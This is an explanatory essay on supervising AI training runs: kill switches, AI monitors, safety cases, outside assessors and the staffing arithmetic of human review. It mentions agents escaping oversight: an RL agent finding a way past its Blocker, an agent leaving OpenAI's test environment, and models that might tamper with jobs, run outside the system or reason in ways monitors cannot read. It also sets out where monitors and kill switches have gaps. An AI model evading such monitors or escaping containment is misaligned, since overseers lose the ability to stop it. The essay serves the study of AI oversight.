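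Anthropic's six-week delay applied to pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it made the decision independently of any safety incidents. The delay postpones more capable models but does not by itself prevent agents from misbehaving during RL, evaluations or internal use.

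### Stopping model output in 35 seconds

On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Each job receives an identification number, which it sends to the inference engine (the software that runs the model) whenever it needs output from a model. The engine then checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission, and rejects the request if a person or a monitor has ordered the job to stop.

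A shutdown doesn't require the job's own code to obey a command. This matters because, as Raj explains, researchers constantly write and change that code, while the inference engines are fewer and more uniform. A model could not restore its permission by tampering with its own job. The Insider adds that OpenAI continually checks for models running outside the system.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from caching: the engines reuse a recent permission for a short time instead of checking again for every request. A thousand agents that each act every ten seconds would take 3,500 actions in 35 seconds, compared with 900,000 in the two and a half hours of the September case. OpenAI is working to eliminate the delay.

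If Control Room fails, the engines reject all requests until it recovers, so an outage interrupts research rather than letting it continue without a way to stop it. In November this safeguard already applied to research on frontier models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only when the instruction reaches Control Room. The underlying research process may also keep running without new output from the model, so a harmful program the model had already started might continue. OpenAI has not published independent test results or said how often it has used the system. Control Room would have solved the mechanical problem in September, but staff would still have needed to know who should give the order.

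### Judging one's own case

The people who approve a run work for the company that wants to train the model. OpenAI addresses this conflict of interest partly through internal measures, namely the dissent report, the vetoes, and access for the board's Safety and Security Committee and for auditors. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that no single level of management holds all the veto power.

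A dissent report is useful only if employees feel free to write an unwelcome one. Around the time OpenAI published the guidelines, it dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They allege that OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, and they warn of a chilling effect on their former colleagues. KJZZ reports that OpenAI denies this and says the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Even if OpenAI is right, employees who believe the researchers may hesitate to write a critical report.

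Outside assessors depend less on the company for their careers than its employees do. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to examine alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the assessors can, depending on the assessment, see saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the staff responsible.

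Apollo has a team of six for four months to test whether models were rewarded in training for subverting their developers' intentions, whether hard tests can provoke subversion, whether models attempted it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. A safety case includes claims about questions like these, so Apollo could find a false claim before it leads to an accident.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable. Apollo may use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's pledge to give outsiders the same access as employees. The assessors can strengthen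 or weaken the argument for a run, but the guidelines give the vetoes to OpenAI's leaders.

A court could take this decision away from the people who normally make it. In September, Florida's attorney general asked for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its safeguards. OpenAI said it was open to working with states on industry-wide rules.

### Abilities that appear during training

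Even an honest reviewer may lack the right evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. This description fits a training run poorly, because the finished system does not exist when the run starts and the model's abilities may change from week to week during training. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty, citing the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability.

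The Road Runner agent took 16 million frames to find a way past the Blocker. A safety case written after 15 million frames could have cited a long, good record and still been wrong about the next few million frames.

One reply is to make the argument depend less on the model's good behaviour, for example by claiming that the model has no internet connection. But containment also depends on the model's ability, since a stronger model may find a gap that a weaker one missed. If a saved version of a model fails in all 300 attempts to escape, its true success rate could still be up to about 1 per cent per attempt, and the result is weak evidence about the version that will exist two weeks later.

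The guidelines partly address this by requiring a safety case to continue a run as well as to start one. A company could approve only a limited amount of further training at a time, test the new version, and approve the next stretch if the safety case still holds. Shorter stretches leave less time for an unexpected ability to go unnoticed, but they require more reviews and cannot reveal an ability that the tests do not measure. thezvi raises a related worry that a safety case that lists risks and answers them individually can still overlook one that nobody listed.

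It is also unsettled how safe a training run must be before it may start. Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, objects that OpenAI seems to treat RL as something that must happen and then tries to minimise incidents. He thinks a company should have to guarantee, before training begins, that it will not interfere with other people's systems. thezvi would accept some expected damage if OpenAI could and did pay for all of it, but not if the possible damage were unlimited. The disagreement matters most for rare disasters, because no quantity of ordinary test results can provide the guarantee Heelan wants.

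### Pausing alone, and proposals for shared limits

A company that pauses training while its rivals continue may fall behind them. OpenAI says that suspending training and evaluation hurt its competitive position, and that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other companies apply comparable standards. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi judged that this left Anthropic in a strong position with Claude Opus 5.5.

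According to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, Altman said in August that OpenAI would continue to act independently while supporting common standards. OpenAI's pauses show that a company can stop training for days or weeks without an agreement, but they are weaker evidence that one would stop for a year.

thezvi suggested that Anthropic should respond by holding back its own strongest models until the end of the year, unless a rival caught up. He asked for no announcement or commitment because of legal concerns about competition law, which can forbid rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell. A rule imposed by government would largely avoid this problem. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also planned a standards body for early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

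Around the end of November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. They argue that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if it could do far more than people can understand. The limits could rise as people come to trust safety techniques more and as human abilities develop. Companies would also have to show that their safeguards were adequate whenever a model was about to cross a set capability threshold. The safety case, now one company's practice, would become a condition for all of them. Altman and Brockman did not specify who would enforce the proposal or what governments would do. The proposal appeared a few hours after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, presented legislative proposals on the pace of frontier development.

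To set the thresholds, OpenAI favours combining other evaluations with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = (1 ÷ probability the model gives to the whole text)^(1/N)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text. If a model gives each correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Better prediction lowers perplexity, so a company would have to present evidence of its safeguards once its model's perplexity fell below a set threshold. For the first threshold, OpenAI wants this evidence to focus on whether people can still monitor the model, because it has found that monitoring gets harder as capabilities increase.

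Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. One reason is that models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same text the same overall probability, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300. If the first has a perplexity of 8, the second has a perplexity of about 5, although it predicts the text no better.

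Pachocki also concedes that perplexity does not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Models acquire much of that skill through RL, so a model could become considerably more capable without crossing a perplexity threshold, even during the runs that OpenAI's safety cases cover. The other evaluations would have to detect the change. OpenAI has published the perplexity of its successive models to encourage a common measure, but InfoCom notes that the figures come from the company's internal code, which outsiders cannot check.

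## When supervision makes learning too slow

Supervision slows learning when an agent has to wait for a person, or when training can't go ahead until people have labelled enough examples. Some delay is acceptable, since a robot that takes three hours to learn a task instead of two is still worth training. But if supervision turns a two-week training run into a two-year one, a company will probably give up either the run or the supervision.

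### The nine cases side by side

The human times below cover very different amounts of learning, so they give only a rough idea of the work involved. For the laboratories, the last column lists errors, most of which endangered nobody.

| Case | Coverage | Response time | Human time | Dangerous acts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking moves in Atari games | Every move for 4.5 hours, then a trained Blocker | Before the move | About 4.5 hours a game | None in two games; about 100 per million frames in Road Runner |
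| Taking over a robot arm | All practice, if the operator pays attention | The operator's reaction time | 1 to 6 hours a task | Not counted |
| Watching a test car in Tempe | At most two thirds of the driving time | Braked 0.7 seconds after impact | One person per car, throughout | One, fatal |
| Answering an agent's questions | Unfamiliar steps, at most 3% of a million in the simplest setting | Before the step | Up to 83 hours at ten seconds an answer | In theory, few that the mentor would have avoided |
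| Comparing clips of behaviour | About 0.55% of steps in Atari games | After the act | About 5 hours a game | Not counted |
| Judging imagined behaviour | 700 clips, no real actions | Before the agent acts | 170 hours | Any danger absent from the world model |
| Automated laboratories | Every plate design, by a program; no approval of single recipes at A-Lab | Before the run for plates; after publication for A-Lab | Not reported | 2 flawed plates of 480; misread results at A-Lab |
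| AI monitors at OpenAI | All RL training of the most capable models | 18 minutes to human review, about 2.5 hours to shutdown | Not published | Not published |
| Deciding whether a run may start or continue | The run as a whole, from documents and tests | Before the start; up to 35 seconds to stop output once ordered | Not published | Unknown |

People can be sure of acting in time only if the agent waits for them, which is possible in an Atari game but not with a car in traffic. Evidence is also scarcest for the largest systems. Saunders and colleagues could count every catastrophe that their Blocker missed, but nobody outside OpenAI can count what its monitors miss.

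### Too many decisions for the people available

For agents that work continuously, the formula for human time becomes a formula for staff:

people needed = agents × actions per hour × share reviewed × seconds per review ÷ 3,600

Suppose 30,000 agents each take 60 actions an hour, and a person needs ten seconds to review each action. The agents take 1.8 million actions an hour, so reviewing them all would require 5,000 people working without a break. Doing this day and night, seven days a week, would take about 21,000 staff working 40-hour weeks. If a filter passes only 0.1 per cent of the actions to people, five reviewers at a time are enough, provided the filter misses nothing important.

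These numbers are close to real ones. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. The company was using these agents, not training them, but the arithmetic is the same. It analysed more than a billion of their decisions from August. If those were all the decisions they made that month, each agent made about 45 an hour.

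Anthropic passes far less than 0.1 per cent of cases to people. One automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect, usually within seconds, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another system reads the agents' transcripts afterwards. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that it picks out one or two cases in every 1,000. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 reach a person. If each of the 50 takes an hour, reviewing them is little more than one full-time job.

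Five reviewers would probably be too few in the example, because the filter passes on the doubtful cases, which take longer than ten seconds to review. At ten minutes each, the 1,800 actions an hour that reach people would require 300 reviewers. No person sees the remaining actions, nearly 1.8 million an hour. If one action in a million is dangerous and the filter catches 90 per cent of those, about four dangerous actions a day go ahead without review.

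A company that doesn't trust its filter can still review everything by making the agents wait. With 100 reviewers instead of 5,000, the agents work at a fiftieth of their normal speed, and a two-week training run takes almost two years.

### Harm that comes before the response

Hiring more people does not help when harm comes too quickly. A person who watches an agent can prevent harm only if:

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < time from the first visible sign to irreversible harm

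Adding reviewers shortens the queue but not the time each review takes. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. OpenAI's monitoring system could take longer than that to pause a training run: 75 minutes at the slowest pace its rules allow.

Making the agent wait for approval removes this problem, but it delays every action, however many reviewers there are, and some tasks don't allow waiting. If each approval takes ten seconds, an agent that would otherwise act once a minute takes 17 per cent longer. One that would otherwise act once a second takes 11 times as long, so a two-week run becomes a 22-week run.

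### Danger too rare to learn from

People can hand supervision over to a trained model only if they can show it enough examples of dangerous actions. In Pong, collecting these would have taken 110 days with an agent that had already learned to be careful. The 30,000 agents in the example take 43 million actions a day. If one action in a billion is dangerous, then even if 5,000 reviewers reviewed every action and never missed anything, they would see a dangerous one only about once every 23 days. Collecting 120 examples, as many as the Pong Blocker needed, would take more than seven years.

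Running more agents would produce examples faster, but each example is an attempted catastrophe that somebody has to catch. The amount of human work also depends on how early in training catastrophes begin. In all three Atari games, they occurred from the start. Saunders and colleagues estimate that if their overseer had needed to watch until the agent reached the second level of Road Runner, the human work would have grown by orders of magnitude.

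### Learning without human examples

People can also hold back learning by supplying the examples, because a program that copies human answers may also copy human limits. Two well-known systems did better without such examples.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, learned the board game Go from the rules alone by playing against itself, starting with random moves. Before each move it searched through possible continuations, and training then adjusted its neural network to match the search's choice of moves more closely and to predict the winner more accurately. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. That version had started from records of human games. DeepMind also trained a comparison network on human games, which predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero but played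 worse.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, to reason by RL without first showing it worked solutions. A program set the reward by checking whether the final answer was right and in the required format. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. It learned to write longer solutions and to go back over its own steps. But the "Zero" in its name refers only to the missing worked solutions, since DeepSeek had started from a model already trained on a huge collection of text, much of it written by people.

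Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that AI should learn mainly from its own experience. They think AI has nearly used up the human data that could still improve a strong agent, and that this data can't contain new theorems or technologies. They also object to rewards based on a person's opinion of an action before its consequences are known, because an agent trained on such opinions cannot discover a better strategy that the rater fails to appreciate. They prefer rewards from the world itself, such as exam results for a teaching program or the measured strength of a new material. A person can still take part, for instance by tasting a cake and reporting whether it was good, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

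The main example is AlphaProof, a program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

However, Go, mathematics and coding are unusually well suited to learning without human supervision, because a program can judge the result almost at once and a failed attempt does no damage. AlphaGo Zero could lose millions of games without harming anyone, but a car learning by trial and error on real roads could hit pedestrians. The case for doing without people is much weaker where no program can judge the result or where early mistakes are dangerous.

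Human examples can still give an agent a sensible start when random attempts almost never succeed, as with the robot arm that failed every attempt without human help. They can also make the result easier to use. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed languages and wrote reasoning that was hard to read, so the company added a few thousand worked examples before RL when it trained the successor, DeepSeek-R1. Even AlphaProof started with human proofs, though it later produced a thousand times as many. Silver and Sutton themselves suggest using a little user feedback to choose and adjust the rewards for a large amount of independent learning.

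People can still oversee an agent that learns without human examples, but doing so becomes harder. Silver and Sutton concede that agents which act for long periods give people fewer opportunities to intervene. They also expect agents to find more efficient ways of thinking than human language, which would deprive monitors like OpenAI's of the written reasoning they rely on. On the other hand, they argue that people could correct a bad reward by trial and error, changing it when they see signs of human concern. This works for harm that builds up gradually, such as a fitness program that slowly overworks its user, but not for sudden harm, such as an explosion.

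They also point out that agents that depend on physical experiments can't improve overnight, because experiments take time. A new drug still needs trials, however clever its designer. In a chemistry laboratory, people would therefore have time to review each experiment, but agents that learn by writing and running code face little of this delay.

### The argument that competition removes the person

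Companies may not want people to supervise AI systems, even where people could keep up. Gwern Branwen argues this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay he later updated. He is responding to a proposal to build only "tool AIs", which give information and leave people to approve and carry out every action. He expects "agent AIs", which act for themselves, to outcompete tool AIs.

His argument begins with speed. Amdahl's law states that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the remaining parts come to dominate. If a person accounts for a fixed part of the time, then however fast the machine becomes:

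greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ share of the time that the person takes

In Gwern's example, a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, so better software can at most double the system's speed. If the software and the person each take ten seconds, removing the person makes the system twice as fast. If engineers first cut the software's time to one second, removing the person makes it 11 times as fast. The temptation to remove the person therefore grows as the software improves. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a case in which human review of code has already become the bottleneck.

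Gwern then argues that people contribute less as machines get better. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, the human players mostly chose among moves the program suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes, even slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. Gwern adds that people who only follow a machine lose the skill they would need to correct it.

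This premise depends heavily on the task. In chess, the program and the person have the same goal, and thousands of games show which of them plays better. In other tasks, a program can score highly while pursuing the wrong goal, as the Road Runner agent did, and an overseer is there partly to catch this. Gwern also notes that human error now causes most airline accidents and doubts whether pilots make flying safer overall. But accident statistics leave out the crashes that pilots prevented.

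The next premise is that customers want results rather than advice. Someone who asks for directions wants to arrive, and would rather not drive at all. This seems right for most routine work, but it is less obvious for decisions where people want someone to be responsible for the outcome, such as surgery or a criminal sentence.

Finally, the argument depends on competition between companies. If one company removes the person and gains an advantage, the others must follow or lose business. Gwern acknowledges that laws, fear of rare disasters and worry about many systems failing together may slow or stop this, but he thinks the competitive pressure will always exist.

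The pressure to remove human reviewers depends on who pays for accidents. Suppose a ten-second review costs 10 cents in wages and prevents a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 million loss. The review is worth $1, ten times its cost, so a company that bears the whole loss should keep the reviewer. If outsiders bear 95 per cent of the loss, the review is worth only 5 cents to the company, which saves money by removing the reviewer. Competition is therefore most likely to push companies to remove reviewers where the harm falls on someone else. A law that made companies pay for that harm would give them more reason to keep reviewers, at least for losses they could afford.

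Gwern also argues that a system learns more efficiently when it chooses which data to learn from and how long to think about each problem. Similarly, a medical trial that adapts as results come in can often stop with a fraction of the usual number of patients. On this view, a system without such choices would be less capable as well as slower. But developers can let a system choose its own training examples and still require approval before it moves money or deletes files.

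The argument that supervision makes learning too slow is strongest when people are in the loop and approve everything an agent does. It is weaker when they are on the loop, because the agent doesn't have to wait for someone who only watches. For example, a trading firm can let its software trade without approval while limiting the size of its orders and giving staff a switch to stop it.

### Reviewing only the steps that nobody can undo

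One reply to Gwern is to let agents work freely and require approval only for irreversible steps, such as sending a payment or erasing the only copy of a file. If one action in 10,000 is irreversible, the 30,000 agents in the example would propose 180 such steps an hour, which 30 reviewers could handle at ten minutes each. Each agent would wait for approval only about once a week, so learning would hardly slow down.

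Saunders and colleagues describe a version in which the program blocks any action that it predicts might lead to an unfamiliar situation. It sends the action to a person, who can judge it later, so nobody has to be on standby. But they require that, for every new kind of catastrophe, the program either block the action itself or make sure that a person is watching.

This reply suits software agents and laboratories, which can usually wait, better than the cases in the table. It would not have helped in Tempe, where no single step was the irreversible one. A car at 72 kilometres an hour is always a second or two from an accident, so its operator would have to approve everything or nothing. The reply also relies on somebody recognising which steps are irreversible, and people often fail to anticipate rare dangers.

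### Models that stand in for overseers

Trained models can review actions as fast as agents take them. The Atari Blocker did this, and so does Anthropic's monitor when it checks every action within seconds. Such a model deals with both the number of decisions and how quickly harm can happen. This is the strongest reply to the competition argument, because a company that uses such a model gives up little speed.

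OpenAI gives up computing power to monitor its AI systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not pass the cost on to customers. The company has not said what share of its total computing it monitors, so outsiders can't work out how much the monitoring slows its research as a whole. Raj reports that safety work of all kinds took about 6 per cent of Anthropic's computing for AI research and development in one week of July 2026. Anthropic cautions that this is an imperfect measure, because safety research can take a lot of time without much computing.

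A stand-in for the human supervisor is weak at catching rare dangers because it learns from examples, and the Road Runner result in the table shows what happens when these are inadequate. A language model has broader information about what people object to, so it may recognise a danger that nobody has labelled. Testing this would require measuring how often the model misses dangers. But according to Infobae, Anthropic assesses its monitoring by coverage, delay and the share of cases it escalates. A monitor could do well on all three and still miss a dangerous action.

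### Practice in simulation

An agent can also learn where its mistakes do no harm. AlphaGo Zero needed no overseer because losing a game of Go has no consequences, and a simulated car can crash repeatedly without hurting anyone. Agents can make many fast decisions in a simulation without causing a problem, so developers who train them this way don't fall behind competitors. They may even save time, since a simulation can run faster than the real world.

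Simulation could also help with rare dangers. Saunders and colleagues suggest first training an agent in simulation to seek out catastrophes, which would produce many examples for a Blocker to learn from without any risk. However, a simulation includes only the dangers that its designers added or its training data contained, so a robot that practises in one may never encounter a cliff.

A simulation must also keep the agent's actions inside it, which OpenAI's test environment failed to do in July 2026. An environment for software agents runs on real computers, unlike a flight simulator, which has no connection to an aeroplane. The skills agents practise in such an environment may also be the ones they need to get out of it.

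### Letting supervision set the pace

The remaining option is to accept slower progress. When OpenAI paused part of its training in August 2026, Altman said "getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum", according to The Next Web. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed a joint letter urging governments to help build tools that could slow automated AI development.

In September Amodei called for government regulation and a wider slowdown. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Altman also urged a slower pace but argued that companies would manage it safely by themselves. President Trump rejected new rules. The disagreement bears on Gwern's argument because a company that slows down voluntarily remains exposed to rivals that don't. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought OpenAI's effort looked genuine,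 but said its strength would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify.

*Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that METR, after examining internal data and interviewing staff, found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

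Outsiders cannot check the finding properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details might show other companies how to go faster. A comparison with the previous year is also weak evidence of the effect of an appeal made in September. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* states that the company would expect its figures to change if developers coordinated their pace.

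How much human review slows a training run depends mostly on the filter, the software that decides which actions people see. Suppose a company has 100 reviewers for its 30,000 agents. If they spend ten seconds on every action, a two-week run takes almost two years, and no company is likely to accept that while its rivals continue. If a filter sends them 0.1 per cent of the actions and they spend ten minutes on each, the company needs 300 reviewers to train at full speed. With 100, the run takes six weeks. The four-week delay is twice as long as OpenAI's pause in RL training in August 2026, but a company is far more likely to accept it than a delay of almost two years. Setting the pace of training by human review is therefore plausible only with a filter.

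Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that pacing should mean giving a company enough time to meet a safety standard rather than imposing a fixed delay. A slower run may not provide the evidence about rare dangers that such a standard requires. At a third of the speed, the 30,000 agents would produce a one-in-a-billion event about every 69 days instead of every 23.
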